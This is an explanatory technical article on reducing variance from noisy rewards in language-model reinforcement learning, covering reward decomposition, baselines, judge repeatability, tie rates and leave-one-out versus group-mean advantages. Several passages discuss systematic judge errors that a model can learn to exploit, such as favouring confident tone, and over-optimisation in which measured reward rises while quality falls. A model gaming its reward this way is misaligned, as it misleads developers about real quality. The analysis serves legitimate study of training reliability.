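# Variance reduction for noisy rewards in language-model reinforcement learning

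## How reward noise enters a policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it to make a model's answers more helpful or better reasoned after pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to continue text. The model writes responses to many prompts, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward.

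Rewards in language-model reinforcement learning are partly noise. The model being trained answers the same prompt differently each time. A language model that grades the answers may give one of them a 7 now and an 8 a minute later, and it repeats some of its mistakes every time. Variance reduction methods produce a steadier update from the same amount of data. Which of them is worth using depends on where the noise comes from. To see this, we have to follow the reward through the arithmetic of a single training step.

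### One training step

Most of these runs follow a policy gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises expected reward, estimated from sampled responses. The "policy" is the model, regarded as a rule for choosing what to do. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented the basic method, REINFORCE, for small neural networks.

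The training program draws a batch of prompts, has the current model respond to each, and assigns every response a reward. It also computes each response's score vector, which is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gave to that response (and is unrelated to the judge's score). The score vector has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that would make the response more likely. The program multiplies each score vector by the response's reward, averages the products over the batch, and moves the parameters a small distance along the average. It then samples new responses from the updated model. In *Shrinking the Variance*, for example, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics with 64 questions per batch and 4 responses per question, so each update averaged 256 products.

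In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$, and $J$ for the expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward, which for a given prompt is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ over all possible responses. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore an average over responses drawn from the policy, which can be estimated by sampling.

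The reward is a plain multiplier in the policy gradient. *Learning to Present* (2026), a paper on training a model to make slides, points out that the gradient acts only on the log-probability, so the reward doesn't need to be differentiable. It can be random, and it can come from a program, another language model or a person. But errors in the reward enter the update at full size, so scoring a response one point too high adds one extra copy of its score vector to the sum. Production systems add other steps around this formula. In *Thomson*, a report on a model for legal, tax and news work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) limit how far one batch can move the model and accept responses from versions up to five updates old, but the reward is still a multiplier.

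### Where the scores come from

A reward model is a network trained on preference data, mostly people's choices between two responses, to score a response numerically. A judge is a language model prompted to score a response, usually with some randomness. A verifier marks a response right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers by what they do. Some compare a final answer with a reference answer, some execute the response (for example, by running a program against its tests), and some are language models that compare the response with a reference. One run can use several of these. Chen and colleagues had judges score reasoning and drafting while programs checked citation format and whether tool calls succeeded. The method in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a reward model and sends a judge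 only the cases where that model is uncertain.

A reward model is usually a fixed function, so it gives the same response the same score every time, including any error, while a language-model judge often gives different verdicts on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each pair of responses 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority. The study shuffled the order of the responses and chose pairs of similar quality, so part of that figure reflects a preference for whichever response came first, and verdicts on easier comparisons would probably flip less. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

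Much of this instability comes from the judge's temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compared judges at temperature 0.7 with the same judges at temperature 0. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation from one scoring to the next, but it hardly changed each judge's severity, meaning its tendency to mark high or low. Lowering the temperature can therefore remove nearly all the randomness in a judge's scores without removing the error.

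### Four parts of a score

That suggests writing an observed score as a sum:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+c(x)+e(x,y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response, $c$ is an offset specific to the prompt, $e$ is an error that depends on the response and stays the same each time it is scored, and $\varepsilon$ is scoring noise that changes each time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the first three terms for panels of judges. The offset includes the average error on a prompt, so $e$ averages zero over the responses to that prompt. Chen and colleagues add the fourth term when they treat a single judge call as the response's expected score plus independent re-scoring noise.

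A judge that marks every answer about tax law a point too low introduces a prompt-level offset. The offset shifts the rewards for all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so it drops out of the expected update, as the next proof shows. But it makes the individual products of reward and log-probability gradient more variable until it is subtracted.

Scoring noise also drops out of the expected update because it averages to zero for any fixed response. In any actual update, it adds variance but no useful signal. Sampling more responses or scoring each one repeatedly reduces this variance, but slowly.

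Averaging over more responses, or over repeated calls to one judge, does not remove the response-dependent error $e$, which this field calls systematic reward error. Suppose that the judge gives too much reward to every response with a confident tone. The average update then includes a push towards confidence, and using a million responses instead of a hundred only estimates that push more precisely. *LLM Judges as Raters* makes the same point about repeated scoring: "replication sharpens a biased estimate."

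Afrin and Shihab prove that this error cannot be identified from the scores alone. If we add any amount $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt to the quality, and subtract it from the error, every score stays the same. The argument also covers several judges that share the error, so identifying it requires either an outside measurement, such as an expert's rating or an exact check of the answer, or a further assumption about how the errors arise.

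Verifiers need a slightly different description, because a right answer can only lose by a mistake and a wrong one can only gain. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as a noisy channel with two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones. If the mistakes depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, the expected reward is

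$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid r^*\,]=\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is the correct mark, 0 or 1, $\rho^{+}$ the rate of false acceptances and $\rho^{-}$ the rate of false rejections. The constant $\rho^{+}$ acts as an offset and drops out. What remains is the true signal, shortened. With 5% false acceptances and 15% false rejections the expected gradient keeps its direction and 80% of its length.

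Gupta and Joshi call such mistakes random and reserve "systematic" for mistakes tied to a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. The two sets of terms do not quite match. A program that compares strings will reject the same odd notation every time, so re-scoring never exposes the error. Such errors still largely cancel over many different responses if no feature that the model could learn predicts which answers are affected, so the dangerous errors are those that the model can learn to trigger.

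### Noise that a perfect reward would leave

Suppose that the judge were flawless. The update would still be noisy, because a batch contains a few hundred prompts out of all those possible and a few responses out of the astronomically many that the model might have written. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the two sources. For a batch of $B$ responses, $m$ to each prompt, the covariance of the estimated gradient is

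$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w+\frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ describes how the products of reward and score vector vary among responses to one prompt, and $\Sigma_b$ how their averages vary from prompt to prompt. Scoring noise sits entirely in $\Sigma_w$. The other term exists because different prompts pull the parameters in different directions, as a question about integrals and a request for a poem may well do, and it grows with $m$ because, at a fixed total, more responses per prompt mean fewer prompts.

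Choi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared one response to each of $B$ prompts with eight responses to each of $B/8$ prompts, using the same baselines for both, computed beforehand from separate responses. Eight responses per prompt gave higher variance at every checkpoint, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics. For a fixed number of responses, the result favours using more prompts with fewer responses to each, but it assumes good baselines, which several responses to the same prompt help to provide.

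### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

A judge that scores from 0 to 10 never gives a negative reward. The update therefore pushes up the probability of every sampled response that scores above 0, even bad ones, and the model improves only because better responses get a bigger push. It makes more sense to reward a response for being better than expected. A baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from the reward to reduce variance, and it must be chosen without using the response being rewarded. The difference $r-b$ is the response's advantage.

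Subtraction would be a poor bargain if it changed where the model was heading. It does not, on average. For a fixed prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1 for any parameters, so their gradients sum to zero. By the same derivation, with $c(x)$ in place of $b$, the prompt-level offset adds nothing to the expected gradient.

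The proof requires the baseline $b$ to be independent of the response $y$ given the prompt, but $b$ need not be constant. The mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt and a prediction made from the prompt alone both meet this condition. *ResT* (2025) gives a token-level version in which the baseline may also depend on the tokens already written, but not on the next one. A baseline that depends on the response being scored can harm training. In the extreme case $b=r$, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

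A miniature shows the gain. Take one prompt and a model with a single parameter that chooses between response A, with an expected score of 6.6, and response B, with 5.4, each with probability one half. Raising the parameter favours A, and the score vector is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline a sampled A gives 0.5 × 6.6 = 3.3 and a sampled B gives −0.5 × 5.4 = −2.7. The average, 0.3, is the right answer, but single samples miss it by 3.0 in either direction. Subtract 6 and A gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while B gives −0.5 × −0.6 = 0.3. Each sample is now exactly right. (Only a one-parameter toy is this obliging.)

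Suppose that A and B are equally good, but the judge scores A 0.6 too high and B 0.6 too low. The baseline works just as well as it would if the difference in quality were real, and every sample consistently favours A although A is no better. A baseline preserves the gradient of the measured reward, which in terms of the four parts is the gradient of expected $q$ plus the gradient of expected $e$. Subtracting the baseline does not change the size of the second relative to the first. Increasing the measured reward more steadily may well bring a run sooner to over-optimisation, the stage at which the measured reward still rises while true quality falls.

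### The running example

As a plausible example, suppose a judge scores responses from 0 to 10, with a mean of 6. The average score varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, because some prompts are harder and the judge is harsher on some. A response's expected score is its average over many re-scorings, and among responses to the same prompt these expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. When the judge re-scores the same response, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. The three variances are 4, 0.36 and 0.64, for a total of 5.0. The 0.36 includes both real differences in quality and systematic reward error, and the scores alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

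The quantity to watch is the average squared advantage, $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2]$. For a single prompt whose expected reward is $\mu$, Zeng and colleagues expand it as

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2]=\mathrm{Var}[r]+(b-\mu)^2$$

so a baseline that misses the expected reward pays the square of its miss. With no baseline at all, the average over all prompts is 6² + 5.0 = 41. Subtracting the overall mean of 6 from every reward leaves 5.0. Subtracting each prompt's own expected reward also removes the variance of 4 between prompts and leaves 1.0.

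| Baseline | Average squared advantage | With a noiseless judge | Share due to scoring noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 40.36 | 1.6% |
| Overall mean (6) | 5.0 | 4.36 | 12.8% |
| Each prompt's expected reward | 1.0 | 0.36 | 64% |

Averaging over $N$ independent responses divides the variance by $N$, so 100 responses, each to its own prompt and with an exact prompt baseline, give about as steady an update as 4,100 without a baseline. Subtracting the overall mean reward achieves most of this reduction and takes almost no computation. The last factor of five requires knowing each prompt's expected reward, which is unknown in practice. Using a baseline that is typically off by half a point raises the variance from 1.0 to 1.25.

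Differences among responses to the same prompt account for 1.0 of the example's 5.0 total reward variance, or 20%, which is in line with measurements. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) computed this share for two ways of turning a list of grading criteria into a reward. It found 15.7% and 17.5% on medical prompts, and 17.6% and 24.1% on science prompts.

The step from squared advantages to the gradient itself requires a simplification. Gradient variance is the expected squared distance between the estimated gradient and its mean. For a single response with score vector $s$ it equals

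$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2(r-b)^2\right]-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$$

and the last term is the same for every baseline. If the squared length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward, the first term is simply the average squared length times the average squared advantage, and the table carries over. Zeng and colleagues note that the literature often makes this assumption without saying so, because the lengths are expensive to compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, calls the expected reward the baseline that minimises variance, which is true only on this condition.

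Without the simplifying assumption, the best baseline for a prompt is a weighted average of the rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2r]/\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$, which gives more weight to responses with longer score vectors. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001) showed in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* that any other baseline adds a weighted squared distance from the best one to the variance. (Their 2004 journal article of the same title treats baselines as additive control variates, quantities of known mean subtracted from an estimate to reduce its variance.) The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, since longer responses tend to have longer score vectors and many judges favor longer responses. The added variance can still be small. If response A in the miniature had a score vector with twice the squared length of B's, the best baseline would be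 6.2 instead of 6, and using 6 would raise the length-weighted squared advantage from 0.96 to 1.00.

A perfectly repeatable judge would not change the 0.36 in the bottom row of the table. That figure is the spread of expected scores among responses to one prompt, and it makes the update noisy because the update depends on which responses the model happened to write. Sampling more responses and more prompts averages that noise away. The spread itself is necessary, because if every response to a prompt had the same expected score, there would be nothing to learn from that prompt. The remaining 0.64 is scoring noise, which is negligible beside 41 but nearly two thirds of the total once a good baseline is in place. Whether to spend on a better judge or a larger batch therefore depends on the split between spread and scoring noise. Scoring each response once gives only their sum, and a spread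 of 0.64 with scoring noise of 0.36 would produce the same 1.0.

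## Measuring the noise before choosing a remedy

To split that sum, we have to score the same responses more than once. This needs only a judge and a stored set of responses, not a training run, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Scoring the same responses again

Chen and colleagues test each judge this way before using it as a reward. They take a fixed sample of $P$ prompts with $N$ responses each and send every response to the judge $J$ times under identical settings. The scoring noise is the variance among one response's scores, averaged over all responses:

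$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}=\frac{1}{PN(J-1)}\sum_{p,i,k}(r_{p,i,k}-\bar r_{p,i})^2$$

Here $r_{p,i,k}$ is the $k$-th score of response $i$ to prompt $p$, and $\bar r_{p,i}$ is that response's mean score.

The stable spread takes an extra step, because we never observe a response's expected score. An average over $J$ calls still contains some noise, so the averages vary more than the expected scores do. Chen and colleagues instead imitate training, where the judge scores each response once. They draw one of the $J$ scores for each response, subtract the prompt's mean, and work out the variance that such draws have on average, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$. This variance estimates the spread and the noise together, so subtracting the noise leaves the spread:

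$$\widehat{\text{SNR}}^2=\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}=\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}-1$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}$ is the variance of expected scores among responses to one prompt.

The estimate can be computed directly as the variance of the response means within a prompt, minus $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}/J$. With four calls per response in the running example, the means have a variance of 0.36 + 0.64/4 = 0.52, and subtracting 0.16 recovers 0.36. The variance ratio is then 0.36/0.64 = 0.56. Without the correction, the ratio would be 0.81, and a judge that scored at random would appear to have a ratio of 0.25 instead of zero.

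Chen and colleagues report the square root, a ratio of standard deviations, which is 0.75 here. A value near one means that signal and noise are about the same size, so about half of the variance within a prompt is noise. They recompute the ratio whenever they change the judge model, the grading prompt, the amount of reasoning or the number of criteria in one call. They found that it predicted whether a reward rose during training, though they call it an imperfect diagnostic and use it only to reject judges whose scores are mostly noise. A rising reward is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that consistently overrated long answers would have a high ratio and a rising reward too.

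The estimate needs a fair number of prompts. With ten prompts, eight responses each and four calls per response, the estimated spread of 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.09, even if the scores are normally distributed and all prompts are equally noisy. The estimated variance ratio could then easily fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Using a hundred prompts reduces the standard error to 0.03 but takes 3,200 calls, roughly as many as six training steps of 64 prompts with eight responses each. Using the same number of calls on 200 prompts, with two calls per response, gives the same precision while covering twice as many prompts.

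A judge at temperature zero causes a worse problem, because it can look noiseless. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had three judges score 60 travel plans for parties of two to eight people, all at temperature zero. Each judge scored every plan five times unchanged and in 55 rewritten versions that kept the itinerary and the facts. Google's Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical input the same score, so its signal-to-noise ratio would be infinite. Yet its scores for rewritten versions of the same plan had a variance of between 0.12 and 1.72 on a ten-point scale, depending on the size of the party and the quality of the plan. Changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travellers moved one score from 3.5 to 5.5. (DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not repeatable even on identical input, with variances from 0.26 to 1.77.)

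Repeated scoring counts this sensitivity to wording as stable spread because it scores each response in only one wording. The sensitivity is systematic reward error under the previous section's definition, and a model could learn to use whichever order scores higher. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the variance across rewritten versions as the noise. This takes more work than repeated scoring, and it works only if rewriting leaves the response's quality unchanged.

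The sample also goes out of date as the model trains. Zeng and colleagues observe that training on verifiable rewards makes a model more deterministic, which narrows the spread among its responses. If the standard deviation of the expected scores fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and the judge stayed the same, the variance ratio would drop from 0.56 to 0.14. The noise can change as well. For parties of five, the variance of DeepSeek's scores on identical input was 0.37 for poor plans and 1.77 for middling ones, so the scores may become much noisier as a model's plans improve from poor to middling. Responses stored before training can't reveal either change, but repeating the measurement on fresh responses from time to time can.

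### How often an advantage has the wrong sign

A variance ratio of 0.56 is hard to picture. Zheng and colleagues convert such ratios into the probability that an above-average response gets a positive advantage, or a below-average one a negative advantage. Take a group, meaning the $G$ responses sampled for one prompt in one training step, and subtract the group's mean score from each. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between a response's expected score and the average expected score in the group. The observed gap is $\Delta$ plus the response's own noise minus the group's average noise. Since that average includes the response's own noise, the subtraction removes a little of it, and the remaining variance is $\sigma^2(1-1/G)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scoring noise. If the noise is normal and independent,

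$$P(\text{correct sign})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a response one standard deviation of the spread away from the mean, $|\Delta|/\sigma$ is the square root of the variance ratio.

In the running example with $G=8$, such a response has a gap of 0.6, and $0.6 / (0.8 \times 0.935) = 0.80$. The probability of the correct sign is therefore 79%, so about one in five such responses is pushed the wrong way. The probability of a wrong sign falls to 14% at a variance ratio of 1 and to 2% at a ratio of 4.

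Most responses lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and these get the wrong sign more often. A gap of 0.3 gives a wrong sign 34% of the time. In the running example, the average over all responses is 30%, assuming that expected scores are also normally distributed.

Zheng and colleagues regard their values as optimistic for this reason and two others: real judges have systematic biases, and noise may be correlated among responses to the same prompt. The last reason is doubtful, because subtracting the group mean removes any noise that raises every score in the group by the same amount, so correlation of that kind makes the signs more reliable.

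The 30% can also sound more alarming than it is. Wrong signs are most common when the gap between two responses is small, and confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm. Because scoring noise averages out over many updates, the figure describes only how much of a single step's work is wasted. This waste matters most when a run has few responses per step.

### Ties and uniform groups

A judge can also fail by giving many responses the same score. If every response in a group gets a 7, subtracting the mean leaves only zeros, and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for a reward that combines a judge's score with whether a plan works when executed. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the expected reward ranks the responses only by their chance of success.

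*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates to measure how often responses in a group receive the same reward. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group with identical rewards, averaged over groups. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. If six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 53.6%, but the group is not uniform and still provides a training signal.

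Zhang and colleagues compared these rates with how well the trained models performed afterwards. The judge checked each response against a list of criteria for the question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The study varied the form of the verdict (true or false, or a mark from 0 to 10), the critique (written before the verdict, after it or not at all), and whether the judge assessed the criteria one at a time or all in one call. Two small models, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, were trained with GRPO, which compares each response with the others in its group, here eight responses to the same question. Two judges, two subjects (medicine and science) and two test sets per subject gave 16 comparisons for each choice. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results.

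Marks from 0 to 10 lowered the tie rate in all eight training settings, and the trained models scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. Putting all criteria in one call raised the uniform-group rate in all eight settings, and the models scored higher in only 6 of 16. So far, fewer ties seem to mean better training. Individual settings fit this much less well:

| Model, judge and subject | Judge's procedure | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Scores on the two test sets |
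|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558, 0.516 |
| | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547, 0.494 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261, 0.321 |
| | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262, 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | Critique, then verdict | 36.3% | 7.3% | 0.140, 0.266 |
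| | Verdict, then critique | 43.7% | 12.6% | 0.153, 0.275 |

In the medical runs with GPT-OSS-20B, dropping the critique made nearly two fifths of the groups useless, but the trained model did no worse. With the smaller judge, writing the critique after the verdict produced more ties than writing it before in all four settings, yet the trained models scored higher in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can mislead the verdict that follows. If so, the gain in accuracy outweighed the harm from extra ties. The evidence is thin in places, because the rates come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting and many of the score differences are no larger than the variation between runs. In a check on a 7-billion-parameter model, marks from 0 to 10 did better in three of four comparisons, and the results for batching were evenly split.

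Tie rates are best read alongside the signal-to-noise ratio, because noise breaks ties. Adding a random decimal to every score would bring both rates to almost zero but teach the model nothing. Groups can also have uniform scores when every score is correct. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, an exact verifier will mark all eight responses right in 43% of groups, compared with 0.4% for a problem it solves half the time. The remedy for a high uniform-group rate may therefore be harder prompts rather than a better judge.

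### The variance of the gradient

All these figures describe scores, while the update depends on their products with the score vectors. Gradient variance can be estimated during training at little extra cost, because training programs usually split a batch into micro-batches to save memory. Zeng and colleagues use an estimator that they take from McCandlish and colleagues' work of 2018. With $M$ micro-batch gradients $g_1,\dots,g_M$ and their mean $\bar g$,

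$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\bar g)=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|g_i\|^2-M\|\bar g\|^2\right)$$

Dividing by $M-1$ gives the variance of one micro-batch gradient, and dividing again by $M$ gives the variance of the mean of the $M$ gradients, which is the gradient the program uses. The right-hand form saves memory because the program needs only the sum of the gradients and the squared length of each.

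Suppose 16 micro-batch gradients have an average squared length of 10 and their mean has a squared length of 1. The estimated variance of the mean is (160 − 16)/240 = 0.6. The measured squared length of 1 includes this noise, so the true gradient's squared length is about 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Chen and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the scores.

The micro-batches have to be independent, so all responses to a prompt should go into the same micro-batch. If each micro-batch held one response to every prompt, the estimate would miss the variance between prompts. Halving every reward divides the gradient variance by four without improving anything, so advantages on different scales should be compared by the ratio of squared gradient length to variance.

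*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) computes such a ratio separately for each prompt, from eight responses. To avoid handling billions of parameters, it takes gradients with respect to the logits, the raw numbers the model turns into next-token probabilities. It doesn't subtract the noise from the squared length of the mean gradient, so a prompt with no signal would still score about one eighth. It also leaves out the disagreement between prompts, which can be a large part of the noise in a real update.

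A bound in *RAGEN-2* (2026) links the score-level and gradient-level measurements. For one prompt, with its expected reward as the baseline, the length of the true gradient divided by the typical error of its estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{G}\times\frac{\text{standard deviation of the stable spread}}{\text{standard deviation of the scoring noise}}$$

In the running example with eight responses, the bound is 2.83 × 0.75 = 2.1. Reaching it would require every score vector to line up exactly with its response's advantage, which is almost impossible in a model with billions of parameters. The bound can therefore show that a judge is too noisy for a given group size, but not that it is good enough.

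Even when the signal-to-noise ratio is poor, better scoring may not be the best use of money. If most of the gradient variance comes from differences between prompts, more prompts will help more. A direct test is to compute the gradient variance twice on the same responses, once with single scores and once with averages of four. The drop is the variance that extra scoring would remove. Using the same responses matters because two separate runs soon have different models, and their gradient variances then differ for reasons unrelated to the scoring.

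### Errors that look like signal

Every measurement so far can improve while the reward gets worse. Suppose the judge in the running example starts always giving confident answers an extra point. Their expected scores move further from those of hesitant answers, so the spread grows and the signal-to-noise ratio rises. Fewer advantages have the wrong sign relative to the judge's expected scores, some ties disappear, and the gradient's direction becomes more consistent.

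They fail together because each compares the judge's scores only with other scores from the same judge. Afrin and Shihab's proof, described earlier, shows that no other method using the scores alone can avoid this failure. Detecting systematic reward error requires outside information, such as expert ratings or an exact verifier on tasks with known answers. Chen and colleagues treat calibration, the match between differences in judge scores and differences in quality as experts see them, as the basis for trusting a reward. Experts can't review every revision of a grading prompt, so the signal-to-noise ratio serves to screen revisions between expert reviews.

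A check against expert ratings has to compare responses to the same prompt. In the running example, most of the variation in scores lies between prompts, and a judge could agree with experts about which prompts are hard while misjudging the responses to each. Averaging several judge calls per response also helps. Suppose that 0.25 of the 0.36 is real quality and the remaining 0.11 is systematic error unrelated to it. Within a prompt, the judge's expected scores would then correlate with quality at 0.83, but single scores at only 0.5. Someone who checked only single scores could easily blame the judge's standards for what is mostly scoring noise. Noise in the experts' ratings lowers both correlations.

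Stronger models are a cheaper substitute for experts. Zhang and colleagues took the majority verdict of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the correct answer on each criterion, or their average mark when the judge gave marks. Switching the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, from true-or-false verdicts to marks from 0 to 10 lowered its accuracy in all four settings, although accuracy was measured slightly differently for marks. Yet the models trained on the marks did better in seven of eight comparisons. This could mean that resolution and repeatability mattered more than accuracy. But GPT-OSS-120B also graded the trained models, so any bias it shares with the judge would count as an improvement. Deciding between these explanations would require a grader with different errors or an exact answer.

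## Baselines from other responses to the same prompt

The best baseline in the earlier table is the prompt's expected reward. Averaging the rewards of several responses to the prompt takes the least compute of any way to estimate it, since most training runs sample several responses anyway. Researchers call such methods critic-free because they don't use a critic, a second network that learns to predict rewards.

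### The leave-one-out mean

The leave-one-out baseline for a response is the mean reward of the other responses in its group. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used it to train a model that plans routes through a set of cities. The idea is older: Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*, credit it to work by Mnih and Rezende from 2016. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to language models trained on human preferences, under the name RLOO. For $G$ responses to one prompt, the estimated gradient is

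$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(r_i-b_i\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

Suppose three responses score 5, 6 and 8, and the baseline for each is the mean of the other two scores. The baselines are then 7, 6.5 and 5.5, and the advantages are −2, −0.5 and 2.5. Each response contributes a term to the update and also helps set the baselines of the others, so no response is generated only to compute a baseline.

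The price is that the baseline is itself noisy. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of single scores among responses to one prompt, scoring noise included. The mean of $G-1$ independent scores has the right expectation and a variance of $\sigma^2/(G-1)$. A baseline pays the square of its miss, so

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_i-b_i)^2]=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,\sigma^2$$

In the running example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0, so the average squared advantage is 1.14 with eight responses, 1.33 with four and 2.0 with two. Going from eight to sixteen would lower it only to 1.07. The advantages in a group share rewards, which creates cross terms in the variance, but nearly all of these vanish because the score vector of an independently sampled response averages zero.

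The independence condition holds only if each reward depends only on its own response. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, study a case where it fails. They train a model so that the best of $K$ responses is good, which makes the credit for one response depend on how well the others did. Leaving response $i$ out of the average is not enough, because its reward still affects the credit of the remaining responses, so they also remove it from the comparisons that set the others' credit. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this baseline cut gradient variance during training by an average of 77.4% compared with an existing method without it. A judge that scores the responses in a group relative to one another would break the condition in the same way.

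### Including the response itself

GRPO subtracts the mean reward $\bar r$ of the whole group, including the response being rewarded. Takashiro and colleagues point out that this breaks the independence condition and biases the gradient. That is true, but the bias is of a very tame kind. The group mean is a weighted average of the response's own reward and its leave-one-out baseline, $\bar r=\frac{1}{G}r_i+\frac{G-1}{G}b_i$, and therefore

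$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

For scores of 5, 6 and 8, the group mean is 6.33 and the advantages are −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, each exactly two thirds of the leave-one-out value. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, a documentation page for the Swift training library, gives the same identity in reverse, with the leave-one-out advantage equal to $G/(G-1)$ times the group-mean advantage for $G$ responses. The two updates therefore point in the same direction in every batch, and multiplying the learning rate of the group-mean update by $G/(G-1)$ makes them equal. Optimisers such as Adam make most of this correction automatically because they divide each step by the recent size of the gradient.

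Comparing raw variances can still be misleading, because subtracting the group mean also shrinks the signal. With two responses, it gives an average squared advantage of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for a perfect baseline, but it also halves the signal, which divides the signal's square by four. Relative to the squared signal, the average squared advantage is 2.0, as before.

The factor does matter in two situations. If groups differ in size, perhaps because the program throws away unfinished responses, the group mean gives prompts with small groups less weight. The other case is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. According to Swift's page, GRPO adds this penalty to the loss as a separate term, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward. When it is a separate term, halving the advantages doubles the penalty's relative weight, so a penalty strength tuned for eight responses is too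 strong for two. Libraries make it easy to switch between the two baselines without noticing this: Dong (2025), in *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, documents a library in which the choice between group and batch mean, and whether to leave the response out, are single settings. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which does more than change the step size and needs separate treatment.)

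### A greedy response or the batch mean

ReMax uses the reward of one extra response as its baseline. The model generates this response greedily, choosing the most probable token at every step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the formula. The greedy response is fixed given the prompt and the current model, so it is independent of the sampled responses and the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

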